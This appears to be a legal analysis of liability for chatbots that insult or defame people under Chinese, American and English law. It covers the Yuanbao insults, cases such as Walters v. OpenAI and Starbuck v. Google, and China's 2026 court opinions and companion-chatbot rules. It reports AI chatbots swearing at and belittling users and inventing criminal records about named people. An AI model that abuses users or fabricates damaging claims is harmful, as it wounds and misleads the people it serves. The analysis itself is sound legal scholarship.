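Before September 2026, not all Chinese courts began by asking whether the provider was at fault. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two copyright cases about AI services that let users generate images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A Guangzhou court found infringement because the service had generated the images, and considered fault only when it assessed damages. A Hangzhou court considered fault from the start. It accepted that a provider has no general obligation to screen all content in advance, but held this one liable for contributing to infringement because it had not taken reasonable care. The court's factors included how famous the character was and how obvious the infringement was; a swear word aimed at a chatbot's user is at least as easy to recognise as Ultraman.

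The 2026 Supreme Court Opinions, published on 7 September, make fault the default. Under Article 3, courts apply Article 1165 of the Civil Code unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. To decide whether someone was at fault, and how seriously, they consider:

- the specific setting in which the AI was used and its degree of autonomy;
- the transparency of the technology and of information about it;
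- the potential risks and how widely they could spread;
- what developers and providers did to prevent infringement, and what was technically possible;
- how far users could foresee and control the harm when they used AI to infringe someone's rights.

The list doesn't specify whether each factor makes the provider more or less at fault. A provider will argue that a highly autonomous model is harder to control, so an insult is less its fault. A claimant can answer that a company releasing such a model to the public needs better safeguards. The article's reference to technical possibility gives the claimant a more concrete argument, because they can cite precautions that other companies already use.

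The Opinions also direct courts to distinguish general from specialised models, and open from closed ones, when they divide responsibility among developers, providers and users. These distinctions would matter if Yuanbao had produced an insult while running on DeepSeek's model. Tencent could not have retrained its competitor's model at will, but it could have filtered the output or chosen another model.

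Article 7 deals with generative AI directly. A person whose reputation, privacy or other personality rights are infringed by automatically generated content can notify the provider. If the provider then fails to act promptly, for instance by stopping generation of the content, it is liable for the resulting damage. The notice must include initial evidence of infringement and the person's real identity.

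*Who is liable when AI-generated content infringes?* (Zhong, 2026) quotes Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme Court's research office, on why the court did not demand more. He said that the output depends on training data, model parameters and the user's prompt, and that providers cannot know in advance what every user will type. Because the volume of output is also enormous, the law cannot require them to predict, review and block infringing outputs one by one. After a notice, however, they can and should act.

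Zhou's argument is persuasive for false statements about strangers, because a provider cannot check whether every person its chatbot mentions has a criminal record. But software can recognise swearing from the text alone, and Cheng points out that China's rules on synthetic media already require providers to review users' inputs and the results by technical or manual means. Subtle contempt is harder to detect, and automatic detectors raise many false alarms, as Zeng, Hasan and He found. So it is reasonable to require providers to use a filter, but not to require that it catch everything.

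### What notice can do after an insult

The notice rule comes from the law on internet platforms. For example, the victim of a defamatory forum post tells the forum's operator, who takes the post down before more people read it. In *Technology Is No "Exemption Card"*, an account of the drafting published in the Supreme Court's newspaper, Jiang (2026) reports that the drafters thought generative AI was similar enough to justify applying the rule by analogy.

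An insult in a private chat does its harm as soon as the user reads it, and no one else will see it. Deleting the message might spare the user from seeing it again, but otherwise notice can only prevent further insults. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, the source of the rule, a platform that ignores a notice is liable only for the further damage. Article 7 refers to "the damage caused", which a court could read more broadly. If the court applies the older limit, the user can claim only for later insults, not the first. Yuanbao abused Jianghan twice within two hours, which is probably too little time for a company to receive a complaint, check it and fix the model.

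Xu Wei (2024) argues in *On the Application of Notification Rule in the Scenario of Generative AI Infringement* that, when the rule is applied to a chatbot, the necessary measures shift from dealing with existing content to preventing its return. The user can identify the content with screenshots or a record of the conversation. The provider then has to avoid generating it again, but only for a limited time and as far as its business model and the state of the technology allow. If the content can no longer be reproduced, the provider should tell the person who complained.

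This scheme works best for a specific falsehood. If a chatbot keeps inventing a conviction for a named person, the provider can block answers that combine the name with the crime. Insults are harder to block because they can take many forms. Banning "stupid" would not stop the model from calling a request "idiotic", and it would hinder users who wanted the word in a story. The provider would have to adjust the model or add a filter for tone, and either change would affect all its users.

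The man in Xi'an had not notified Tencent before the New Year insult, but Jianghan had complained publicly six weeks earlier. Xu would accept notices from people whose own rights were not infringed. Article 7, however, refers to notice from the rights holder, so on its wording Jianghan's complaint does not trigger the rule for the man in Xi'an. The complaint may still help him as evidence that Tencent already knew of the problem.

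Users also bear the cost of a first complaint. In his later article on damages, Xu argues that this cost is not part of the damage, because a provider is often not at fault before it receives notice. If the provider ignores a valid notice, the user can recover the cost of sending further ones, and the provider's inaction may even amount to intent.

### Can a provider be liable before anyone complains?

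Article 7 makes a provider liable for ignoring a notice, but does not expressly excuse one that was careless before the notice. Xu's work on the original notice rule supports this narrow reading, since he considers the rule a ground of liability, not an exemption. However, Liu Xinyuan's *People-Centred AI for Good* (2026), in the Supreme Court's newspaper, calls it the "safe harbour" rule, which suggests that a provider that reacts promptly is protected from liability.

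Article 3 fits the narrow reading better. Under it, courts are supposed to consider what a provider did to prevent infringement, which would hardly matter if the provider's duties began only after a complaint. A provider could reply that Article 3 covers every kind of AI tort, while Article 7 is the special rule for generated content and begins with an instruction that courts be cautious about holding these providers liable.

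The drafting history makes a complete safe harbour unlikely. Jiang reports that the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, discussed companies that ignore obvious infringements and did not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code to them. That article makes a provider jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights through its service and did nothing. Chinese lawyers call this the red flag rule, because no notice is needed when the infringement is obvious. The rule fits test case A poorly, since no user there is infringing anyone's rights. Article 1165 leads to much the same result more simply, because a company that ignores an obvious fault in its own product is not taking reasonable care.

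Cheng would go further and deny providers the notice rule altogether, because they answer for their own output, not somebody else's post. He published this view six months before the Opinions, which did not adopt it. *Deconstructing the Framework and Reconstructing the Regulatory Regime* takes a middle position, combining a duty to respond to complaints with a duty of active prevention. The courts will probably adopt this position too. Liability for damages would usually depend on notice, but a provider could be liable before receiving notice if it had no serious safeguards or already knew about the problem.

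The Chinese search company Baidu lost a case over false statements in its AI answers. On 25 September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his own name. Baidu's AI answers included the false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe, according to Legal Daily's *Public Attention to the "First Case" of Reputation Infringement by an AI Model* (2026). Li sent a formal letter and complained repeatedly through Baidu's advertising hotline and a Beijing government hotline, but the claim never fully disappeared. He sued, demanding that Baidu delete the falsehoods, apologise at the top of its home page for eight months, and pay 150,000 yuan for lost earnings, plus damages for distress.

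Baidu argued that AI hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of a technology at an early stage, and that the law should treat Baidu as a neutral technical service. The court disagreed, finding that the answer clearly identified Li and was bound to lower his reputation, and that Baidu was at fault. Baidu remained liable after an appeal. Li received no compensation, however, because the technology was still at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps. According to NetEase's *AI answer that gave a lawyer "three years in prison" ruled an infringement* (2026), Li said in September 2026 that he had received a written apology, and his name appeared to be blocked in AI answers.

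Baidu's failed defence resembles Tencent's statement that the January abuse was "a low-probability anomaly". This suggests that rarity alone may not protect a provider. The case doesn't settle whether a provider can be liable before it is notified of the problem, because Li had complained many times before he sued. He received no money even though the case involved a false statement of fact about a named person, in a search service open to everyone, so a user insulted once in private is unlikely to receive any.

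### The user who asked for it

Article 7 also covers users who maliciously induce a chatbot to produce infringing content, for instance by entering prompts designed to do so. Such a user is liable to the person harmed. If the provider then receives a notice and fails to stop the output or block the prompts, the victim can claim against both the user and the provider. The Beijing Internet Court had reasoned similarly about Sun, who made degrading pictures of a member of his WeChat group. Cheng notes that the court called the software a tool and held that Sun had decided for himself what to make with it.

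The man in test case C is not that kind of user, because he asked for jokes about himself, without malice. The rule protects other people from whoever types the prompt. If he had uploaded a photograph of a colleague instead, he might have been liable to the colleague.

His request still weakens his claim, because he could expect jokes at his own expense, and a court could reduce his damages under Article 1173. The provider will also point out that he asked for a *merciless* roast. But agreeing to jokes about a haircut, or even about one's whole appearance, does not obviously cover jokes about a disability mentioned in passing, so a court would probably find that those went beyond his consent.

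Fault may be easier to prove here than in test case A. An insult in reply to a spreadsheet question is hard to foresee, but cruelty is an obvious risk of a roast. The provider allowed the chatbot to perform one, and could have excluded disability as a subject or had the chatbot ask which subjects were off limits. Cheng treats a provider as acting intentionally if its service exists mainly to insult or defame others. A general chatbot that agrees to a roast is far from that, but the example suggests that a provider is more readily held responsible for risks it has built into a feature. Because the man invited mockery, however, he may have a weaker argument than the user in test case A that the chatbot infringed his rights at all.

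A user who provokes a chatbot into insulting them in order to sue should recover nothing under Article 1174, because they intended the harm. The provider would have to prove the provocation, which it could do with its chat logs. Tencent said in January that it had found no provocation by Jianghan in its logs, and it would find it hard to retract that statement in court.

### Proving fault in the spreadsheet case

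The man in test case A first has to prove that the chatbot produced the words. A screenshot helps, but a screen recording like Jianghan's is better because it is harder to fake. He probably needs to prove fault only if he wants damages, which also require serious mental harm and a causal link. The Hangzhou ruling does not remove this burden. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* summarises it as holding that developers are not automatically responsible unless users can show fault and harm.

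The provider holds most of the evidence about fault. It knows what it tested, which filters were running and how many people had complained. The user can find public complaints and compare the product with its competitors, but cannot inspect how it works. In practice, courts may therefore expect the provider to produce some of the evidence. Cheng quotes a Hangzhou copyright judgment under which a provider is at fault unless it can prove that it took the necessary measures available at the time, or that an ordinary company in its position would hardly have noticed the infringement. The formal burden of proof still lies with the claimant, but a provider that produced no evidence of its precautions would be taking a risk.

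The Opinions offer some procedural help. According to Jiang, Article 17 requires judges to guide the parties in submitting complete evidence on time, and to use expert assistants and technical investigators when a case depends on how the AI works. Few people will litigate over one rude reply, and if the provider hadn't heard of any earlier ones, the man would probably lose on fault anyway. He should still report it, because his complaint puts the provider on notice if the chatbot abuses him again and gives the next user evidence that the provider knew of the problem.

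## What do China's AI service rules forbid, and how are they enforced?

Regulators do not have to prove that an insult caused serious mental harm, so they can act on one that would never support a claim for damages. China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has issued two relevant sets of rules jointly with other government departments. The 2023 Interim Measures cover almost every chatbot open to the Chinese public but address abuse only in general terms. The 2026 Companion Measures, which apply only to services for continuing emotional interaction, expressly forbid verbal abuse of users.

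### The general duties since 2023

The 2023 Interim Measures apply to any service that uses generative AI to supply text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, so they covered Yuanbao in both incidents. Their definition of a provider includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface. DeepSeek therefore also had duties under the Measures if Tencent obtained its model that way, but probably not if Tencent ran its own copy.

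Article 4 requires providers and users to respect other people's lawful rights and not to harm their physical or mental health. It specifically forbids infringing rights to likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information. This list omits dignity, the right that a private insult is most likely to infringe. A regulator could still rely on the general reference to lawful rights, but would have to decide whether one rude reply infringes dignity, the same question that makes test case A uncertain in court. The article also bans violent and pornographic content, but it isn't clear that a stock obscenity on a New Year card is either.

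Test case C may fit better, because Article 4 also requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination, including discrimination based on health, when they design algorithms, choose training data and run the service. Such measures should arguably prevent a roast that mocks the user's disability. The provider could reply that discrimination means treating people worse than others, and that its chatbot mocks everyone who asks.

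Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so Tencent could hardly present itself to the regulator as a neutral carrier of a model's output. This approach to responsibility is closer to Cheng's view of civil liability than to the Supreme People's Court's notice rule.

A provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities (Article 14). This duty applies no matter who complained, so Jianghan's public complaint in January could have obliged Tencent to correct the model for everyone, including the man in Xi'an, whom the civil notice rule would not help. But if "get lost" is merely rude and not unlawful, Article 14 required neither a correction nor a report. Press accounts of Tencent's replies mention an investigation and improvements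 to the model, but no report to the regulator.

Article 15 requires providers to offer a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits, and tell people the result. Article 18 also lets users complain directly to the authorities. Doing so costs little, and officials can obtain evidence that users could not get alone, because Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. But officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, so a user can't count on seeing what the provider disclosed.

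The penalties are mild. Under Article 21, the authorities first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those provide none, the authorities may warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they may order it to suspend the service. PwC's *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services Finalised* (2023) notes that the government dropped fines from the draft. A provider whose chatbot swears at someone would therefore face a fine only if another law allowed one. The Personal Information Protection Law allows large fines, but for misusing data.

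### A ban on verbal violence

Five government departments, led by the CAC, published the 2026 Companion Measures on 10 April 2026. The Measures took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they supplement the 2023 rules. Article 8(1) forbids providers from generating content that insults or defames others. Article 8(2) is more useful to an insulted user because it expressly protects users. In Latham & Watkins' translation, it bans "language violence damaging users' dignity and mental health".

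The Measures do not define verbal violence. Guo Qian's *New Rules on Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) sets out the Chinese text, which lists the phrase as an example, followed by a word meaning "and the like". The ban can therefore cover belittling that contains no swearing, if it does the same kind of harm.

The same text joins dignity and mental health with "and". A provider could argue that content must damage both, so an insult that merely offends would be lawful. A regulator could answer that the phrase describes a type of content and doesn't require medical proof in each case. That seems the better reading for a rule meant to prevent harm, but it remains untested. The question matters little in test case B, because the belittling ended in diagnosed depression, so both dignity and mental health are at stake.

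Article 10 would also require her provider to monitor the service, promptly correct systematic errors, keep logs and be able to protect users' mental health. If the provider notices extreme emotions, it must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If she shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, it must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact (Article 13). After two hours of continuous use, it must remind her how long she has been using the service.

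Article 8(2) is a simpler basis than Article 8(5) for acting on the chatbot's claim that the user's friends are right to avoid her. Article 8(5) bans services from damaging users' real relationships by pandering to users or making them emotionally dependent. A chatbot that belittles its user is not pandering to her, so the regulator would have to show that the abuse made her more dependent on it.

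### Assistants that become companions

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt only if they involve no such interaction, so calling a chatbot a work assistant does not by itself exempt it.

Even so, the Measures would almost certainly not cover the January coding session. Jianghan wanted a working emoji feature, and the abuse did not turn his request into an emotional relationship. The man in Xi'an wanted a greeting image. Both incidents also happened months before the Measures took effect, but the result would probably be the same today. The roast in test case C imitates a comic personality, but one evening of jokes isn't obviously "continuing". The shop owner's card in test case D is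 an ordinary design task.

General chatbots are harder to classify because the same app can fix code and listen to someone's troubles. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Feng Yiran in *Changes in Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* (2026) that the crucial word is "continuing". She warned that a tool would break the rules if it quietly acquired an emotional memory and gradually became a companion. In Cui Shuang's *Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Must Not Cross the Red Line* (2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, also points to long-term memory and assigned characters, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person.

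These tests depend mainly on how a company designs its product. A broader test would depend on how each person uses it, so an ordinary assistant could count as a companion service for someone who confides in it every night. The duties in the Measures favour the first approach. For instance, a provider must assess the safety of a companion service before launching it, and can't do so if the service becomes a companion only because of how people use it. But the exclusion in Article 2 depends on whether the service involves continuing emotional interaction, and a provider that knows many people regularly confide in its chatbot will find it hard to deny that the service does.

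Suppose the woman in test case B had talked every night to Yuanbao instead of a companion app. If only design counts, she would need to show that Yuanbao's memory, persona or other features sustained the relationship. Tencent gave the chatbot's logo a pair of eyes in March 2026 to make it seem more human, according to DoNews' news page on Yuanbao, but that is weak evidence. If her actual use counts, several weeks of intimate conversation would be strong evidence. Oddly, the ban might then also cover a rude answer to her coding question but not the same answer to a stranger.

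Companies have responded to the uncertainty by removing features. Tencent closed Yuanbao's agents, which are chatbots with their own characters or functions, on 30 June. The makers of two rival chatbots, Doubao and Qianwen, closed theirs on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the closures partly to the vague definition of emotional interaction and the cost of compliance (Song Xinyue and Wen Muxia, *New Rules on Anthropomorphic AI Take Effect*, 2026). Zhang added that platforms had too many user-made agents to check one by one. The closures make it easier for the three companies to say that they offer assistants, although users can still confide in the chatbots through the ordinary chat window.

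*Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) also criticises the definitions. It proposes a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties would help when one company trains the model and another gives it a personality, since the Measures put nearly all their duties on a single "provider".

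### How the final text differs from the draft

The CAC published a draft of the Companion Measures on 27 December 2025, days before Yuanbao abused Jianghan. The draft applied to services that imitated human personality and interacted emotionally with people. It did not require the interaction to be continuing, and it did not exclude work assistants. *Quick Review of the Draft Measures on Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei, 2026) identified "emotional interaction" as the term that determined the scope and suggested it needed further clarification.

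Under that draft, Jianghan could have argued that a chatbot that told him to get lost was imitating an irritable person and engaging him emotionally. That argument would have been strained, because he had asked about code, and the final text leaves little room for it. The drafters finished the text after both Yuanbao incidents and still chose the narrower scope, but there is no sign that they considered insults from work assistants.

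The ban itself changed less. The draft already forbade harming users' dignity and mental health through verbal violence, but its list of prohibited activities applied to users as well as providers. The final version is addressed only to providers. Under the draft, the provider in test case C might have claimed that the user broke the same rule by requesting a cruel roast, and the final wording avoids that argument.

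The final text also entitles users to copy their chat history, whereas the draft only let them delete it. For the woman in test case B, a complete record of several weeks would be much better evidence than a few screenshots. However, the draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The final text still requires an intervention, but a human does not have to carry it out.

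### Fines, summonses and app stores

Unlike the draft, the final Measures provide for fines. As under the 2023 rules, the authorities must first apply any penalty that another statute provides. If there is none, they can issue a warning or public criticism, order a correction and have the provider suspend new registrations or related services. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the circumstances are serious, they must order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000). If the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes actual harm, the fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

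The fine in test case B could fall in the higher range if the regulator accepts that depression is harm to health and that the abuse contributed to it. The fine would go to the state, not to the woman, and would matter little to a large company. DoNews reports that Tencent made a profit of 58.1 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, which equals the maximum fine about every 27 seconds. The damages in Yin's voice case were also higher than that maximum.

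Orders that interrupt the business are a greater threat. Under Article 29, officials can summon a company's legal representative or senior manager and require corrections if its service poses a considerable safety risk or an incident occurs. Companies with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment that covers how they handle complaints. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

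A companion app called EchoMe was removed from app stores before the Measures took effect. Feng's newspaper, *Southern Metropolis Daily*, had found that users of several such apps could skip the mode for minors and that the chatbots made sexual remarks. On 28 May the local regulator in Hangzhou told the paper that it had made EchoMe withdraw for corrections, and the app was still unavailable in late July. For a small company, two months without new downloads may cost far more than 200,000 yuan. The case also shows that regulators react to press reports, though these reports concerned children and sex, which regulators treat as more urgent than rudeness to adults.

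### The 2026 campaign

Chinese regulators often enforce internet rules through campaigns, announcing priorities and pushing platforms to remove content in bulk. On 12 February 2026 the CAC announced a month-long clean-up for the New Year holiday, with AI misuse among its targets (Jiang Chenglong, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). Yuanbao insulted the man in Xi'an four days later. No penalty against Tencent for that incident or the January one has become public.

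A larger campaign, "Clear and Bright: Rectifying Chaos in AI Applications", began in April. It first focused on unregistered models, weak safety filters, missing AI labels and poisoned training data (data corrupted to influence a model). According to the CAC's *First Phase of the Campaign Against Chaos in AI Applications* (2026), by 6 July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also removed over 6 million items of content and dealt with more than 26,000 accounts. The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) gave a much lower figure during the previous year's campaign. There were more products to find in 2026, and a single platform can host thousands of agents, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI products had become worse.

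The second phase turned to harmful content, including impersonation, vulgarity and material that endangers children. The CAC counted a further 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps in *Second Phase of the Campaign Against Chaos in AI Applications* (2026). The CAC's examples fall into seven groups, none of which concerns a chatbot insulting its user. The closest involves agents whose profiles and conversations contained pornography or other material harmful to minors. Another group covers violent and vulgar content, but the offenders in that group were account holders who published it.

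The second-phase statement does mention Yuanbao, crediting it and three other chatbots with stricter checks on training text and limits on prohibited output. Yangcheng Pai's *Regulator Urges Doubao, Yuanbao, Qianwen and Other Models to Make Corrections* (2026) adds that the authorities had pressed the four to check themselves for content harmful to minors. If the analyst who blamed programmers' rude notes was right, cleaner training text might also make Yuanbao more polite, though the campaign had other aims.

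The lack of a known penalty is weak evidence that insults go unpunished, since a regulator can summon a company or order a correction without announcing it. The regulator does publicise some sanctions. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that three platforms received measures in April, including inquiries, correction orders and warnings, for failing to label AI content properly. The labelling rule is clear and a missing label is easy to verify, whereas an official would have to decide whether an insult was unlawful before penalising it. Users can report an insult through the channel for AI misuse that the CAC opened in June. Xingsha Times' *CAC Opens a Reporting Area for AI Misuse* (2026) lists vulgar and violent content among the channel's 14 categories of problem.

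### Does a breach prove fault in court?

Neither set of measures gives an insulted user a right to compensation. Article 21 of the 2023 rules refers to administrative, public-order and criminal penalties, and Article 30 of the Companion Measures refers only to action by the authorities. The draft Companion Measures cited the Civil Code as a legal basis, but the final version doesn't. The omission probably means little, because the final text's list of laws is open-ended and the Civil Code applies anyway. A user who wants compensation still has to sue under Article 1165 of the Civil Code.

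A breach can nevertheless be evidence of fault. In Liang's case, the provider cited its security assessment and filing as part of its evidence of care, so a claimant should be able to cite a missing assessment as evidence of fault. Both sets of measures are departmental rules, which rank below statutes. A court can use them to determine what careful companies do, but it does not have to find negligence whenever a company breaks one.

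How strongly a breach indicates fault depends on which duty was breached. If one abusive reply were enough to breach Article 8(2), and that breach were enough to prove fault, providers of companion chatbots would in effect be strictly liable. The Hangzhou court rejected strict liability for a general chatbot, and the Supreme Court has made fault the default. It would be more consistent with those positions to treat an unlawful output as a reason to examine the provider's precautions. A failure to monitor the service, answer complaints or correct a known problem is stronger evidence of fault, because the company could have done those things.

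The breach must also have contributed to the harm. If the provider in test case B never showed the two-hour reminder, it broke a rule, but the woman would have to explain how a reminder would have protected her from the insults. If she complained in the first week and nobody responded, the connection is much clearer, because the provider neglected its duty to handle complaints and the belittling continued until she became ill.

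Compliance is not a complete defence either, because the claimant can point to precautions beyond the minimum. The campaign has publicised several. In Zhejiang, for example, regulators had companies improve their models' judgement of meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. Such tests would suit a provider that has already apologised for one outburst. They are also relevant to what was technically possible, one of the factors in Article 3 of the 2026 Supreme Court Opinions.

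## Can an American or English user sue over the insult?

American and English law have no equivalent of the general personality right in China's Civil Code. An insulted user has to sue under one of several torts, most of which judges developed to deal with conduct worse than rudeness. The torts that compensate for distress, for example, require extreme or repeated conduct, and often intent to cause distress. In the United States, the provider may also argue that the Constitution or a federal statute protects its chatbot's output.

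### Defamation needs a reader and a fact

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court listed the five elements of defamation in Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party and refer to the claimant. The third party must understand that it is defamatory, and the claimant must suffer injury. Other states word the list differently, but they and English law also require that the statement reach a third party. The man in test case A was the only person who read the chatbot's reply, so he has no defamation claim.

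Jianghan's defamation claim would also fail because "idiot" is not a statement of fact. American courts ask whether a reasonable reader would take the words as a factual claim. AEI, an American think tank, gives the example of the preacher Jerry Falwell, who sued *Hustler* magazine over a parody advertisement suggesting that he preached drunk and had had sex with his mother. A jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have believed the advertisement. English judges similarly hold that "mere vulgar abuse" is not defamatory. Yuanbao's complaint that Jianghan wasted other people's time every day is slightly closer to a factual claim, but most readers would take it as bad temper.

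A provider therefore faces more risk under defamation law if its chatbot invents a criminal record for someone than if it swears. The American cases so far have been about fabrications of that kind.

### Falsehoods about other people

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The lawsuit was real but had nothing to do with Walters. According to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*, OpenAI first argued that ChatGPT was a tool, not a publisher. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the claim in a one-page order with little explanation. In May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, she decided the case for OpenAI without a trial.

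*Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the judge's three independent grounds for ruling against Walters. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT made mistakes and confirmed within 90 minutes that the output was wrong. Second, Walters could not show even negligence, and as a public figure he had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Third, he admitted that the output had done him no harm.

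The ruling on negligence matters most to an insulted user. Walters argued that it was careless to release a chatbot known to invent things. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's reply that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for all mistakes, however hard it had tried to prevent them. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its precautions "industry-leading". A user who argued only that chatbots are known to insult people occasionally would probably lose for the same reason.

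Goldman, a law professor who thought the lawsuit hopeless, still saw a problem in this reasoning. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would measure it against, while a small competitor might not meet that standard. The ruling is also only one trial court's decision, on facts that favoured the company. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and was suspicious of the answer from the start.

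Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger case in some respects. He sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs from the previous ten weeks. These included accusations of raping a minor, stalking and shooting a man in the leg, and he says all the accusations were invented. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the claim. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and considers only whether he could conceivably win. Her ruling allows Starbuck to seek evidence from Google, but it decides very little about whether Google is liable. Google accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so she did not have to rule on that.

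Some of Starbuck's allegations are weak. To show publication, he relied partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe an AI he called a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams thought the AI might have kept such a count and reported it correctly. That may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but a language model can generate a precise number without consulting any record. Starbuck also described two people who had approached him about the accusations, and their testimony would be much better evidence if he can find them.

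Adams distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled on a full record of what Riehl saw and knew. Google's warnings were not before the Delaware court, so Adams left their effect for later. She added that Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. Starbuck had complained to Google in public posts in December 2023 and February 2024, and in two letters to its legal department in July and August 2025. All the outputs he sued over came after those letters. If he can prove that the right people at Google knew and did nothing, he will have the evidence of fault that Walters lacked.

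Other claims have settled or are moving slowly. Starbuck's earlier claim against Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled after about four months. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says that Google's AI invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts, that Wolf River wants over $100 million, and that the case returned to a Minnesota state court in January 2026. If those facts are right, readers believed the output and Wolf River lost money as a result, whereas Walters admitted that neither happened in his case.

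An English court might well have rejected Walters's claim too. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks this would be hard to show if the statement's only reader did not believe it. She also considers it unsettled who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) argues more firmly that companies operating AI do not get the legal protection given to companies that only host users' content.

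### When only the subject reads the falsehood

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. He feared what would happen if the story reached his neighbours, but he had the same difficulty suing for defamation as the man in test case A until somebody else read it.

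noyb (2025), an Austrian non-profit that brings privacy cases, therefore complained on his behalf under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data law that Norway also applies. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct what is wrong. It doesn't matter whether anyone else has seen the data. The complaint asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine, but did not seek compensation.

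OpenAI's warnings that output may be wrong helped it in Georgia, but noyb cites them in this complaint as an admission that the company cannot comply with the accuracy rule. No regulator has yet ruled on that argument. According to noyb's page on the case, the Irish regulator had taken the lead by June 2025, and the complaint was still pending in late November 2026.

An English user could rely on the same principle, because the United Kingdom kept it in its own version of the GDPR, and could also sue for compensation, including for distress. But the principle applies only to information that can be accurate or inaccurate, so it doesn't cover "idiot" or "get lost". The woman in test case B might have a slightly stronger claim. When the chatbot tells her that her friends are right to avoid her, it implies that they do avoid her, which may be false. Even then, the claim would address only that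 detail about her friends and not the cruelty, which is her real complaint. American federal law has no general equivalent of this principle.

### The shop owner's card

In test case D, 200 customers have seen the obscenity on the New Year card, but it contains no statement about anyone. The shop owner would have to argue that the card falsely implies that she chose those words for her customers. Quinn Emanuel describes a class action against xAI in which women make a comparable argument about sexualised images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs. They say the images defame them by giving the false impression that someone had photographed them that way.

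The shop owner also sent the card herself, and someone who knowingly passes on a defamatory statement about herself usually cannot blame its author for the publication. A comment to section 577 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges, professors and practising lawyers, recognises an exception. The author may be treated as the publisher if the claimant was unaware of the defamatory content when she passed it on and the circumstances made it likely that she would do so. The shop owner could argue that she did not notice the obscenity and that the chatbot made the card to be sent. The provider would answer that the exception suits a blind person who asks a friend to read a letter aloud, and that the shop owner could have looked at the card.

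If she can prove publication, her lost sales are good evidence of damage. As a private person, she would normally have to prove negligence rather than actual malice, but after *Walters* she would need evidence about the provider's precautions. In England, she would have to show serious harm to her reputation. If the shop is a company, it would have to show serious financial loss.

A pending English case may clarify how far a provider is liable for the images its chatbot makes. Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. Howse (2026), in *xAI liable for enabling Grok's deepfake sexualized images, UK lawsuit argues*, reports that she bases the claim on the model's design and wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images. Even if a court would make such an order to protect one person's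 likeness, it might hesitate to order a company to prevent all rudeness by its chatbot.

### Extreme distress and mere insults

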